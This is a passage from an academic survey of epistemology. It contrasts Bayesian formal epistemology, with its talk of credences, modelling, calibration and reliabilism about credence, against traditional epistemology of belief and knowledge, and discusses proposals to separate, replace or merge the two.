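Richard Holton argued in 2014 that people think about probabilities but do not have credences. Bayesians suppose that a man who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely has an attitude of strength 0.7 towards rain. On Holton's view, the man fully believes that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, so the number is part of what he believes. People say "I believe there is a 70 per cent chance of rain", but not "I believe to the 70 per cent level that it will rain". People had no theory of numerical probability until the seventeenth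 century, and Holton thinks they probably then acquired beliefs about a new topic rather than a new kind of attitude.

Holton puts more weight on a common mistake. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports a survey that asked experienced physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. When the physicians got the facts as percentages, fewer than one in ten got the answer right. When they got the same facts as counts of women, about half did. If the physicians had been reasoning with their credences, Holton argues, the percentages should have been easier, because Bayes' theorem uses exactly those quantities. Counts make the arithmetic easier, which suggests that the physicians were reasoning about numbers in the ordinary way.

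A Bayesian can accept this about problems on paper. How well physicians calculate with stated percentages may be weak evidence of the confidence that guides them when they treat their own patients. Holton also accepts that people have doubts. Someone who hears rumours about his friend Brutus may stop trusting him with secrets while still believing that he is honourable. But on Holton's view, the man is only keeping two possibilities in mind, and he may have no opinion about which is more likely.

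Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, accepts part of Holton's argument. Someone who thinks that Richard III probably murdered his nephews has a belief with "probably" in its content. Weatherson adds that a second person may think the first is probably right, and so believe that Richard *probably probably* murdered them. It is easy to repeat "probably" within a belief, but much harder to make sense of a degree of confidence in a degree of confidence.

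But people are also more confident of some things than of others, and Weatherson argues that this comparative confidence is an attitude in its own right. It affects what they do. For example, a theatregoer may avoid Shakespeare's play about Richard because she is less confident than she used to be that it is accurate. We can use a method from Ramsey to define credences from such comparisons. Suppose a bag contains a red, a green and a blue marble, and she thinks each is equally likely to be drawn. If she is exactly as confident that her train will be on time as she is that the marble will not be blue, her credence that the train will be on time is 2/3. Similar comparisons define every other fraction.

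On this account, comparisons of confidence explain behaviour, and the numbers summarise those comparisons. This answers Horgan well, because comparative confidence is real even if nobody has a number in her head. It answers Holton less completely, because he thinks people often do not make the comparisons. Weatherson's construction requires the comparisons to be reasonably coherent, and he allows that some pairs of propositions may not be comparable.

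Holton also points out that beliefs resist change in a way that credences should not. Suppose a historian has concluded after careful research that a letter is genuine. She then learns something that would have left her undecided had she known it at the start. Weatherson agrees that she may leave the question closed, on four conditions:

- Further evidence against her view must make her more willing to reopen the question.
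- If she does reopen it, she may not count her earlier conclusion as evidence.
- Reopening it must be costly enough to justify putting it off.
- Being wrong must not be too costly.

He thinks credences help explain this pattern, because a fall in the historian's confidence can explain why she eventually reconsiders and help determine whether she was right to do so.

The phrase "degree of belief" adds to the confusion because it can mean more than one thing, as Williamson (2020) observes. De Finetti defined it as the rate at which a person would bet, but that rate is unclear for someone who bets differently from one day to the next. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, describes the more usual view today, on which a credence is a mental state with many connections to choices and other attitudes, none of which defines it. He doubts that credences are beliefs about probabilities, partly because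 it is hard to find one concept of probability that applies to every proposition. He also points out that a person can be unsure whether something has a certain probability. This second point is weaker, since Weatherson's "probably probably" seems to describe that situation.

Lennertz's proposal that credences are thoughts about how strongly the evidence supports something avoids the first difficulty. But Wolfgang Schwarz objects that it turns a disputed norm into a definition. Carnap thought that a person's credence *should* ideally match the support her evidence provides, while Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and Jeffrey disagreed. They could not have disagreed if having a credence meant having an opinion about that support.

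*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) also does without credences. It identifies confidence with a stronger or weaker feeling that people have about their own thinking, and it places probabilities in the content of beliefs. This accounts for degrees of confidence without a graded kind of belief. However, if people can compare the strengths of these feelings, Weatherson could apply Ramsey's method to them too.

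### Probability without psychology

Formal epistemologists may not need credences if probabilities measure something outside the mind. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, argues that when people ask how probable a theory is on the evidence, they are asking how strongly the evidence supports it. On this view, support is a relation between propositions that determines how confident people should be but does not depend on how confident they are.

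The argument uses cases of old evidence, like the one about Mercury and Einstein's theory. Suppose a woman draws a ball from an urn and sees that it is black. She then learns that someone had tossed a fair coin to choose between two urns, the first with nine black balls out of ten and the second with one out of ten. She reasons that the probability of a black ball was 0.9 for the first urn and 0.1 for the second, so the probability that hers was the first urn is 0.9. This is good reasoning, but the 0.9 and 0.1 she starts from are not her degrees of belief that the ball was black. She saw the ball, so she is certain that it was black, whichever urn it came from.

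A Bayesian can interpret 0.9 and 0.1 as the credences it would have been rational to have before getting any evidence. Climenhaga argues that other cases of old evidence rule out this interpretation too, and that degrees of support explain why the reasoning is good.

The proposal is compatible with most views about what people should believe. Support could be precise or imprecise, and there could be one correct measure of it or several. If there are several, two people with the same evidence may rationally have different credences. Climenhaga does not deny that people have credences, but even if Holton were right that they don't, Bayes' theorem could still describe how evidence supports hypotheses. Norms for credences would be harder to defend, since advice to be 90 per cent confident is of little use to someone whose confidence does not come in degrees.

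### Does translation change the subject?

In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson criticised Carnap for replacing everyday concepts with exact ones. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. The textbook may be correct, but it does not explain what he wants to understand.

Hájek and Lin describe several places where Bayesians seem to do the same. Traditional epistemologists ask whether a belief is justified, while Bayesians mostly ask whether credences are rational. Translating "justified" as "probable on the evidence" assumes one side of an old dispute. Suppose a man identifies birds by their song and is nearly always right, but doesn't know how he does it or that he is good at it. According to *reliabilism*, his beliefs are justified because a reliable process produces them, whereas according to *evidentialism*,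 justification depends on his evidence, which may be weak. A theorem about probability on the evidence is about justification only if something like evidentialism is true, and Hájek and Lin note that very few Bayesians have defended it.

Other questions are lost when epistemology is put in Bayesian terms. Traditional epistemologists want to know how perception, memory and testimony give people knowledge, but Bayesians usually write "E" for whatever a person has learned and start from there. Philosophers also debate whether people should assert only what they know. A Bayesian might say that assertion is an act like any other, so people should assert whatever has the best expected results, but neither side was looking for that answer.

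Carnap replied to Strawson that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that some jobs need a more specialised tool. He called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one *explication*. His example was the zoologists' concept of a fish, which excludes whales although people had long called them fish. Zoologists changed the subject slightly, and this improved biology.

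This reply works when the new concept serves the purpose for which people wanted the old one. High probability serves some of the purposes of justification, such as helping people decide what to rely on, but the blue bus and lottery cases suggest that it doesn't serve all of them. Formal epistemologists can also use epistemic logic, which represents knowledge without credences and which Williamson used to discuss Gettier's problem. So the complaint is a good reason to check each translation, but not to avoid formal methods.

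### False precision

Hájek and Lin also describe the complaint that credences are supposed to be perfectly precise numbers, while people's confidence is not so precise. Nobody is 0.7312 confident of rain. Standard Bayesian models assign a number to every proposition a person could consider, although nobody has an opinion about all of them. A result that depends on these features may be an *artefact* of the mathematics, with no counterpart in the world.

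Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, gives an example from voting theory. When people rank three options, a majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. In 1983 William Gehrlein assumed that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, and found that the chance of such a cycle rises with the number of voters, from about 5.6 per cent for three voters towards 8.8 per cent for very large groups. This worried people who care about democracy, but cycles seem to be rare in practice. Christian List later proved that the chance of a cycle shrinks towards zero as the group grows if voters depart from Gehrlein's assumption in certain systematic ways, however slightly.

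The assumption makes every contest between two options as close as a coin toss, however many people vote. If 51 per cent of people preferred A to B, a million randomly chosen voters would almost always produce a majority for A. The result about cycles was correct, but it depended on a perfect balance that real populations do not have.

One answer to the complaint about precision is to treat only some features of the numbers as representing a person's opinions. Suppose a woman is more confident that her train will be late than that it will rain, and more confident that it will rain than that the museum will be shut. Credences of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 fit these opinions, and so do 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. A late train is one and a half times as likely as rain in the first set and three times as likely in the second, so someone who models her with either set may rely on the order of the numbers but not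 on their ratios.

On this approach, which Roussos takes from Jeffrey and Joyce, the woman can leave some comparisons unmade as long as the gaps in her opinions could be filled coherently. If she also thought the museum more likely to be shut than the train to be late, no set of credences would fit, and we could criticise her. This keeps much of the Bayesian theory of coherence while dropping the claim that people have exact credences. But the theory becomes harder to use for decisions, because someone offered a bet on rain at odds of 2 to 1 may need an exact credence in rain.

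### Symbols, and a complaint in reverse

Another worry, shared by some who use formal methods, is that formal work shuts out philosophers who could contribute to it. In 2000 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticised the enigmatic style of much philosophical logic and asked for more explicit discussion of how the models relate to the concepts behind them. He wanted more contact between formal and non-formal philosophy, and worried that formal philosophy might die out.

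This harms formal work too. A mathematician can check a proof, but the error is often in the step from the theorem to a claim about people, and philosophers who cannot read the theorem will have trouble noticing it. In the dispute over dogmatism, for instance, Miller accepted White's calculation but objected to his assumption about what the woman learns.

The models require less mathematics than their symbols suggest. Titelbaum explains a method that reduces many problems to listing the possible combinations of true and false claims and adding up their probabilities. Suppose Bob is certain that the match will be off if it rains, and he is twice as confident of rain as of no rain. His credence in rain must be 2/3 and in no rain 1/3. Since rain would cancel the match, his credence that it will go ahead should be at most 1/3. Branden Fitelson has written a program that solves many such problems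 once someone has put them into algebra. Neither helps with more advanced results, such as the theorems about accuracy, where readers have to rely on authors to explain what the assumptions mean.

Some Bayesians have been just as dismissive of traditional epistemology. Jeffrey, who wanted to replace belief with degrees of belief, denied that knowledge was as important as philosophers generally thought. Yet he wrote elsewhere that "we know" any acceptable probabilities for life on Mars must satisfy certain rules. This was not inconsistent, since one can think a concept overrated and still need it. Hájek and Lin report that some Bayesians claim not to understand talk of belief, and that this baffles traditional epistemologists, since small children understand such talk.

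A more serious criticism concerns thought experiments. Experiments showed that wording and order can affect people's verdicts about Gettier cases. In a 2024 book, Williamson adds a criticism based on the statistical idea of *overfitting*. A scientist who adjusts a curve until it passes through every data point will usually fit the errors as well as the facts. He thinks philosophers do something similar when they add a new condition to a theory for each new counterexample. If even a few of the verdicts on those counterexamples are mistaken, the theory becomes more complicated and less accurate.

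A simple theory that conflicts with one or two verdicts about cases may still be the best available, but it has to fit most of them, as a curve has to fit most of the data points. Gettier's verdict that Smith lacks knowledge is among the more secure ones. Traditional epistemologists have seldom accepted such a theory, because a definition meant to hold in every possible case fails if it has a single exception.

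### Formal epistemology as modelling

In the replies so far, defenders of the models concede that some of the mathematics is not literally true of people. Roussos builds a general defence on this concession, arguing that formal epistemologists who study how people ought to think are best understood as making models, as scientists do.

His example of a model is an equation for the fish in a pond. Let N be the number of fish, as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. Then next week's value is

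4 × N × (1 − N).

If the pond is 20 per cent full, it will be 64 per cent full a week later and 92 per cent full the week after. Crowding then cuts the population to 29 per cent. The equation leaves out fishing and the differences between individual fish, and treats time as a series of weekly steps. The number 4 in the equation fits this pond and perhaps no other. A biologist who uses the equation studies it in place of the pond, then applies some of the results to the fish.

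Formal epistemology is indirect in the same way. Pettigrew's book on accuracy is mostly about mathematical functions that represent a person's opinions. He proves theorems about these functions and draws conclusions about how people's opinions should fit together.

A model of fish is supposed to resemble fish, but a model of ideally rational thinkers is deliberately unlike ordinary people. Roussos explains how it can still be about ordinary people by comparing it to a caricature of Winston Churchill as a bulldog. The picture is *of* Churchill but shows him *as* a bulldog, and viewers are meant to conclude that he was pugnacious, not that he had four legs. Similarly, a Bayesian model is about ordinary people but represents them as ideally rational.

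The models contain two kinds of idealization. Galilean idealizations distort something, as when a physicist treats a surface as frictionless or a Bayesian gives every proposition an exact credence. Aristotelian idealizations leave things out, as when decision theorists consider only a person's beliefs and desires. The table lists reasons modellers can have for including such falsehoods. The first three come from the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who wrote about economics, and Roussos adds the fourth.

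| Reason for the falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| It makes almost no difference | Ignoring air resistance when a stone falls a short way |
| It limits the model to certain cases | Using a model without air resistance only where air resistance hardly matters |
| It makes the problem manageable for now | Leaving out air resistance and adding it later |
| People ought to be that way | Assuming that nobody is less confident of a conclusion than of a premise that entails it |

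An economist and a philosopher may both assume consistent preferences in a model, the economist because most people's preferences are nearly consistent and the philosopher because they *ought* to be. Roussos therefore thinks that a model is normative if someone uses it for a normative purpose. Titelbaum thinks that a model is normative if it is meant to fit normative facts, such as that it is irrational to believe a contradiction. Roussos objects that an architect's model of a planned building becomes a standard for the builders, though the facts it fits stay the same.

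The two views agree that verdicts about what is rational are important evidence. Roussos treats them as data, which philosophers should clean up through careful reflection and may sometimes reject as outliers. Lukas Beck and Marcel Jahn go further and argue that a normative model succeeds simply by fitting these verdicts and extending the pattern to new cases. On their account, even a machine-learning system that nobody understands could be a good normative model. Roussos replies that fitting familiar cases is not enough reason to trust a model in unfamiliar ones, and that such a system would not explain why anyone should follow its verdicts.

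Because a model contains deliberate falsehoods, its users need a guide to which results to believe. Roussos calls this guide a *key*, like the legend of a map. For example, suppose a philosopher thinks people need to respect only the logical connections they know about. The usual mathematics cannot separate known connections from unknown ones, so she assumes that the people in her model know them all, an assumption called logical omniscience. Her key should tell readers not to criticise anyone for failing to know a difficult theorem, and not to use the model to study mathematical reasoning.

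### Modelling or bad theory

Roussos argues that formal epistemologists have no good alternative to making models. Otherwise they are proposing theories, which are supposed to be true without exception. Rosanna Keefe, for instance, wants every implication of her work on vague language to be taken literally, and does not dismiss any of them as artefacts.

If some of the unrealistic assumptions in Bayesian epistemology do not describe norms, the theory contains plain falsehoods and has no method for separating them from the norms. If they all describe norms, people are irrational whenever they fall short of them. Mathematicians would then have been irrational for not knowing whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true before anyone had proved it, which seems wrong.

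A defender might say that the theory applies only to people who have a precise opinion about everything, or that other philosophers should remove the unrealistic assumptions. Roussos answers that this is what modellers do when they restrict a model to certain cases or leave a complication for later.

The dilemma will not persuade everyone. Carr accepts that people who are not logically omniscient fall short of a genuine norm, and explains the reluctance to criticise them as a matter of convention. But to avoid the dilemma entirely, she would also have to defend every other idealization, including exact credences for all propositions, which seems much harder.

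Roussos admits that modelling has drawbacks. A conclusion such as probabilism may depend on an assumption that is neither a norm nor approximately true, which makes it unclear what the conclusion means for real people. One remedy is to build a more realistic model and check whether the conclusion still holds, but this is often difficult or impossible even in physics. Another is to vary the assumption, as the economist Amartya Sen did in 1970 for theories of social welfare. Some theorists had assumed that we can fully compare one person's welfare with another's, and others that we cannot compare them at all. Sen studied which results hold when we can compare them partially.

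The other main drawback is that each model has a limited scope. Physicists model water as a continuous fluid to study waves and as a collection of particles to study how ink spreads, and neither model is the true one. Epistemologists may likewise have to use epistemic logic for knowledge and probabilities for evidence, without a single theory that covers both. Roussos leaves open whether a unified theory will come eventually, but doubts that any one model will provide it.

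On this view, a counterexample is an objection only if it is the sort of case the model is meant to cover. Williamson, who regards model-building as a major source of progress in philosophy, thinks the way to defeat a model is to produce a better one. The danger is that modellers can dismiss every awkward result as an artefact. Roussos answers that they should state the key and the model's limits in advance. That helps, but he concedes that the boundaries will be fuzzy. Bayesians could say, for instance, that their model covers uncertainty about the world and not about logic, but many scientific questions involve both.

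In a 2023 book, Daniel Greco recommends what he calls modest modelling, which means using idealized models where they help without assuming that a complete and accurate theory lies behind them. Titelbaum mentions a similar idea about belief and credence. If each is a simplified model of a very complicated mind, useful for different purposes, we should not expect a general rule for translating one into the other. The lottery paradox would then show that the two models do not combine, which is no more alarming than having two models of water. But physicists know enough about molecules to explain why both models of water work. We have no comparable account of the mind, so it is hard to say which model to trust when they conflict, as in the case of the dark shop.

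### Simulated cases

If models are representations that people study to learn about something else, they have a lot in common with thought experiments. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman argued in 2021 that philosophers should use computer simulations for many of the same reasons they use thought experiments, and that simulations are better for some purposes.

In 2007, for example, Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses the treatment that looks best to her, and conditionalizes on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. In the simulations, groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better treatment. When everyone sees the same unlucky early results, they may all give up the new treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence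 that would correct the mistake.

It would be difficult to reach this conclusion by imagining the scientists, because it depends on how many chance events add up over time. Simulations also let researchers check how far a result extends. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the size of the group, the amount of data and the difference between the treatments. They found that sharing less helps only when the problem is very hard, for instance when the treatments are almost equally good. A story about one group would not have shown that. A single invented case can show that a more coherent story is sometimes less probable, but Angere needed simulations to show how often this happens.

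Other thought experiments have no obvious substitute. A programmer could simulate a million people in Smith's position, but she would have to decide what counts as knowledge before the program could classify any of them as knowing. Pesonen, who has also compared the two methods, holds that models produce intuitions and do not replace them. Zollman's scientists all revise their credences as Bayesians recommend, but a group that shares all its evidence may still abandon the better treatment. The simulation does not determine whether such a group is irrational or only unlucky, so philosophers have to think about the simulated case much as they would about an imagined one.

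## Should the two styles be joined?

Someone can value both thought experiments and models and still doubt that the philosophers who use them are working on the same subject. Hájek and Lin argue both sides of this question, first as a "bad cop" who sees little in common between traditional and Bayesian epistemology, then as a "good cop" who sees a single project. They warn that both traditions are very varied. In 1971 I. J. Good counted 46,656 possible kinds of Bayesian, and Hájek and Lin put epistemic logic on the traditional side because it deals with knowledge rather than credences. They therefore separate the traditions by whether they study belief or credence, which doesn't exactly match the division between prose and mathematics.

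### The case for separation

The bad cop begins with the central concepts. The belief that it will rain represents the world as being a certain way and is true or false, whereas a credence of 0.7 in rain does not seem to represent the world as being any particular way. Suppose a woman thinks that tomorrow's weather is already settled, so that the chance of rain is either 1 or 0, and is 70 per cent confident that it is 1. Her credence in rain is 0.7, although she is certain that the chance is not 0.7. A credence can be more or less accurate but not true, so the usual conditions for knowledge do not apply to it directly.

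The two traditions also address different questions. Hájek and Lin remark that if Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* had been about credence instead, its section on limits would be short, because a person can form a credence in almost any proposition she considers. Traditional epistemologists argue about whether justification depends only on things a person can tell from the inside, such as her experiences and reasons. Bayesians rarely discuss this, and nearly all of them assume that rationality depends only on such things. Traditional epistemologists also ask whether knowing how to ride a bicycle is a kind of knowing that something is the case. This question has no Bayesian counterpart because there is no such thing as "credence how".

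Bayesians have their own concerns, such as whether a rational person may have imprecise credences and how credences should combine with preferences to determine what she does. Traditional epistemologists have nothing like the Bayesian decision rule, which is to choose whatever has the highest expected value. They also pay little attention to preferences, which can be rational but cannot be true or false.

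These concerns lead to different kinds of theory. A traditional epistemologist might defend reliabilism, or the contextualist view that the standard for "knowing" something varies with the conversation. A Bayesian is more likely to propose a numerical constraint on credences. The best known is David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which someone who knows that the chance of an event is 0.3, and has no better information, should have a credence of 0.3 in it. Traditional epistemologists can find it odd to care so much about this, since people seldom know the chances of anything.

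Many of the differences between the two styles reflect what philosophers have chosen to write about, and Hájek and Lin suspect that a good deal of this is an accident of history. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage tied credences to action, but others might have treated them simply as a record of uncertainty, and Bayesians could have studied perception and memory all along. These differences in habit don't show that the two styles have different subjects. The difference between representing the world and being more or less confident is more fundamental, though how fundamental depends on whether credences are a kind of belief, which philosophers dispute.

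### Questions in pairs

The good cop notes that both traditions evaluate people's opinions about the world, and asks what makes those opinions good. Opinions can be good in several ways, so Hájek and Lin get ten questions about belief, each with a counterpart about credence. Here are four of the pairs, slightly simplified.

| About belief | About credence |
|---|---|
| What makes a person's beliefs rational as a set? | What makes her credences rational as a set? |
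| What makes a single belief rational? | What makes a single credence rational? |
| What makes a belief knowledge? | What makes a credence like knowledge? |
| Can we defend our belief in an external world against the sceptic? | Can we defend our high credence in one? |

The traditions are closest on the first pair, because the lottery and preface paradoxes arise only for someone who has both beliefs and credences and wants them to fit together.

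Neither tradition has much to offer on the second pair. If someone has a credence of 0.6 that a shop is open and 0.3 that it is not, probabilism implies that the two credences are irrational together, but not which one is irrational. Traditional epistemologists have written much about when a single belief is justified, but surprisingly little about when it is rational. Hájek and Lin suggest that the two traditions work on this question together, instead of waiting for one to produce a theory that the other can copy.

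For knowledge, they try translating the conditions that traditional epistemologists have proposed. For example, the counterpart of a sensitive belief is a high credence that would have been lower had the claim been false. They present this only as a first attempt, and it does not cover credences in the middle of the scale. Someone who has a credence of 0.5 in heads after carefully examining a coin seems to have an opinion very like knowledge, but the condition does not apply because her credence is not high. Moss's proposal that credences can themselves be knowledge handles this case better.

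### When is a credence reliable?

Translation has gone furthest for reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), one of reliabilism's main attractions is that it promises to explain justification in terms of reliability, which we can understand without any other epistemological notion. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a reliable process is roughly one that produces mostly true beliefs. William Alston asked instead whether the grounds on which a person bases a belief make it likely to be true. As Tang points out in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Goldman's idea does not apply to credences as it stands, because a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false.

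In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn (2014) prefers to understand the reliability of a process in terms of *calibration*, a notion he takes from Ramsey. A person is well calibrated if, for instance, 30 per cent of the things in which she has a credence of 0.3 are true. Dunn argues that it is a mistake to equate reliability with producing credences close to the truth, near 1 for truths and near 0 for falsehoods, because a process can have one without the other.

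A well-calibrated forecaster can be less accurate than a poorly calibrated one. Suppose two weather forecasters live where it rains on 30 per cent of days. One gives rain a probability of 0.3 every morning, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his average squared error is 0.21. The other says 0.9 before every wet day and 0.1 before every dry one. Her average squared error is 0.01, but she is not well calibrated, because it always rains when she says 0.9 and never when she says 0.1.

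Tang builds on Alston's idea by proposing, roughly, that a credence is justified if it matches the objective probability of the proposition given the ground on which the person bases the credence. If it rains on 70 per cent of the days when a barometer falls, someone who relies on a falling barometer should have a credence of about 0.7 in rain.

Pettigrew's blog post *What is justified credence?* (2017) argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, properly understood, count exactly the same credences as justified. It also raises what Pettigrew calls the Connection Problem for both accounts. If justification is only a matter of matching a frequency or an objective probability, it is unclear why anyone should want justified credences.

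Pettigrew's solution is to count a credence as justified if, given the person's ground, no other credence has a better expected score for accuracy. Suppose the first forecaster's only ground is that it rains on 30 per cent of days. His expected squared error is 0.21 if he says 0.3, 0.22 if he says 0.4, and higher than 0.21 for every other number. So his credence of 0.3 is justified, and the reason to want a justified credence is that he can expect it to be the most accurate one on that ground. Pettigrew shows that this account, too, picks out the same credences as Dunn's and Tang's. The account joins an idea from informal epistemology to the Bayesian measures of accuracy.

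These theories still do not fit easily with the Bayesian norms. Suppose a man's barometer is falling, and it rains on 70 per cent of such days. His knee is not aching, and it stays dry on 40 per cent of the days when it doesn't ache. If he bases a credence of 0.7 in rain on the barometer and 0.4 in dry weather on his knee, each credence matches the frequency for its own evidence, but they add up to 1.1. Someone could then sell him bets that lose him 10 cents whatever the weather. A reliabilist could require him to base both credences on everything he has noticed, but the reason would be that his opinions should fit together, not that either habit is unreliable. Some philosophers are now looking for a theory that keeps both reliabilism and the Bayesian norms.

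On the other hand, reliabilism can help with the man who has a credence of 0.6 that the shop is open and 0.3 that it is closed. We can't tell from coherence alone which credence is wrong. But if his grounds make it 70 per cent likely that the shop is open, then by reliabilist standards his 0.3 is right and his 0.6 is too low.

Zhao's *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence* (2022) objects that Tang's account does not properly explain how one credence can be more justified than another, and repairs it with further ideas from Alston. Clifton's *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics* applies reliabilism to statistics. On this view, the credences a statistical analysis produces are justified, compared with the alternatives, if they are on average closest to the objective probabilities.

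### Replacing informal epistemology

Reliabilism about credence assumes that each tradition has something the other needs. Richard Jeffrey, who wanted to do without belief, thought Bayesians could manage alone. He and some other Bayesians also challenged traditional epistemologists to explain how beliefs should guide decisions as exactly as Bayesians can explain it for credences. In their view, traditional epistemologists who cannot do this seem not to know what they are talking about.

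Several philosophers, including Ross and Schroeder, have responded to this challenge. Lin defends everyday reasoning from full beliefs as a manageable way for people to achieve some of what Bayesian decision theory recommends. Hájek and Lin note that most such responses rely on Bayesian decision theory in some way. This suggests that a good theory of belief has to take account of credences, but it doesn't follow that belief is dispensable.

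A more general argument for replacement is that formal work is more exact. It forces philosophers to state their principles precisely and lets them prove what follows. The results are often unexpected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* points out. Pettigrew (2020), in *Formal Methods*, gives an example from Thomas Aquinas, who argued that if everything is capable of not existing, then at one time nothing existed. One way to formalize the premise is "for each thing there is a time at which it does not exist". But it does not follow that there is a time at which nothing exists, just as everyone in a town can sleep at some time without the whole town ever being asleep at once.

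Translation can also expose an ambiguity. When David Lewis put Anselm's argument for the existence of God into logical form, he found that one premise had two meanings. The first makes the argument valid but the premise implausible, and the second makes the premise plausible but the argument invalid.

These examples support using formal methods but not replacing informal ones. The logic shows that Lewis's two premises differ, but readers need informal judgement to tell which is plausible. Pettigrew also warns against concluding too much when an argument's formal translation is invalid, since the argument might be valid in a richer logic, or its premises might make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

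Other critics want to replace informal epistemology with science. Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout object to what they call Standard Analytic Epistemology, the dominant approach in English-speaking philosophy. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Is Epistemology Guilty of “Institutional Neglect of Science”?*, Trout complains that epistemologists rely on their intuitions about imagined cases and on false theories of how the mind works.

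Commenters replied that science cannot settle the central problems. One of them gave three claims about scepticism that each look true but cannot all be:

- Your experience is consistent with there being no external world.
- If your experience is consistent with a claim's being false, you don't know that the claim is true.
- You know that there is an external world.

Charles Pigden answered that we should obviously reject the second claim, because it would rule out scientific knowledge, which exists. Tyler Hildebrand replied that this answer also seems to depend on intuition, since experiments do not establish that their results amount to knowledge. Kenny Easwaran preferred to say that there are several ways to use the phrase "scientific knowledge", and that he would choose a useful one that counts us as having such knowledge.

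The same example tests the proposal to replace informal epistemology with Bayesian models. Since the three claims cannot all be true, a coherent person's credences in them can add up to at most 2. She might have a credence of 2/3 in each, or be certain of any two and reject the third. The mathematics rules out being very confident of all three, but it does not settle the original problem of which one to doubt.

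### Dismissing formal epistemology

The opposite proposal is to ignore the models. The main argument for it is Horgan's claim that people do not have credences. Even if he is right, this is no objection to epistemic logic or belief revision theory, which do not use credences.

Traditional epistemologists also cannot easily dismiss formal models consistently, because they make claims about probability themselves. Someone who argues that agreement among witnesses makes their story likely to be true, or that a good argument may have a conclusion less certain than its premises, makes a claim that a calculation can confirm or refute. She can reject a particular model by showing that one of its assumptions does not fit the case, as Duddy did for witnesses who agree on incidental details, but this requires engaging with the model.

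Bayesian statistics grew partly out of Savage's work on personal probability and is now a standard part of scientific practice. An epistemologist who thinks the theory is worthless would also have to explain why it is so useful to scientists.

### Dividing the labour

A more peaceful idea is that each tradition should handle the questions it is good at. Hájek and Lin suggest that something like this has happened with scepticism. Traditional epistemologists have concentrated on Descartes's worry that an evil demon might be deceiving us in everything we perceive, while Bayesians have concentrated on Hume's problem of induction, which asks how the past can justify our expectations about the future. If this division is sensible, Bayesians can leave Descartes's problem to traditional epistemologists and later translate the best answer into Bayesian terms.

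But the two problems are connected. Many Bayesians accept regularity, the norm that a person should give probability 0 only to what is impossible. A deceiving demon is possible, so by this norm everyone should have some credence that one exists. Coherence alone also allows a person to be nearly certain that she is a brain in a vat. White's proof shows that a theorem about credences can pose a problem for an informal answer to the sceptic, so those who give such answers can't ignore it.

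Bayesians have not solved their own half of the problem either. They have proved *convergence theorems*, which show that under certain conditions people who begin with different opinions will come to agree as evidence accumulates. But Hume asked what justifies our belief now that the sun will rise tomorrow. Learning what we would believe at the end of an infinite inquiry does not help, and as Hájek and Lin point out, the sun will have burned out by then. To answer Hume, a Bayesian has to explain why some initial credences are better than others, which takes the kind of argument traditional epistemologists specialise in.

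Another way to divide the work is to use full beliefs for people with limited time and memory and credences for ideal thinkers. Hájek and Lin mention this as a reason why the traditions might not have diverged by accident. But Titelbaum and Staffel have tried to make Bayesian theories more realistic, and epistemic logicians study the knowledge of ideal thinkers, so both concepts are already used for both kinds of thinker.

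It still makes sense for individuals to specialise, since few people have time to become expert in both probability theory and the literature on testimony. But the examples suggest that specialists in one field sometimes need to know the results of the other.

### Merging the two

The philosopher Vincent Hendricks wanted closer contact between the two styles more than a decade before Hájek and Lin wrote. In 2006 *Philosophical Studies* devoted a special issue to the subject. Its introduction, *Bridges Between Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, said that mainstream and formal epistemologists had "unfortunately proceeded largely in isolation from one another". It presented seven invited papers that used formal tools to support, sharpen or undermine informal ideas. In the same issue, Hendricks and John Symons noted that mainstream epistemologists had paid little attention to epistemic logic,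 although the closely related logic of possibility and necessity was central to metaphysics.

Hájek and Lin go further and conclude that the two traditions are complementary approaches to a single subject. A shared subject does not require a shared method. Geologists date rocks both by the fossils they contain and by the decay of radioactive elements. They have no reason to give up either method, but if the two produce very different dates for the same layer of rock, at least one date is wrong. Similarly, epistemologists can study the same question in different styles, but they have to explain any conflict between their answers.

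A more serious worry is that merging the two styles would push out questions that are hard to state formally. Testimony, one of the traditional sources of knowledge, is an example. Suppose a stranger tells a traveller that the station is on the left. A Bayesian can ask how likely the stranger would be to say this if it were true and if it were false, and work out how confident the traveller should become. Traditional epistemologists ask whether she may believe him without any evidence that he is honest. A model can represent a trusting traveller and a suspicious one with different initial credences, and both may be coherent. In Bayesian terms, the question becomes which initial credences are reasonable. The model does not answer that question, and someone who studied only the model might not notice it.

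Other questions, such as those about knowing how and about assertion, would be lost altogether. A merger in which every question needed a Bayesian version would therefore make epistemology poorer. Hájek and Lin instead want each tradition to look at the other's work and ask whether it suggests a question of its own.

Joining the two styles sometimes changes the mathematics, for example when Bayesians ask what their "E" stands for. If Williamson is right that a person's evidence is what she knows, a woman who sees a red table in good light learns that it *is* red. If the table is white but lit by a red light, she learns only that it *looks* red, although she cannot tell the difference. If she has the same starting credences as before and conditionalizes on the table's looking red, she becomes 97 per cent confident that the white table is red.

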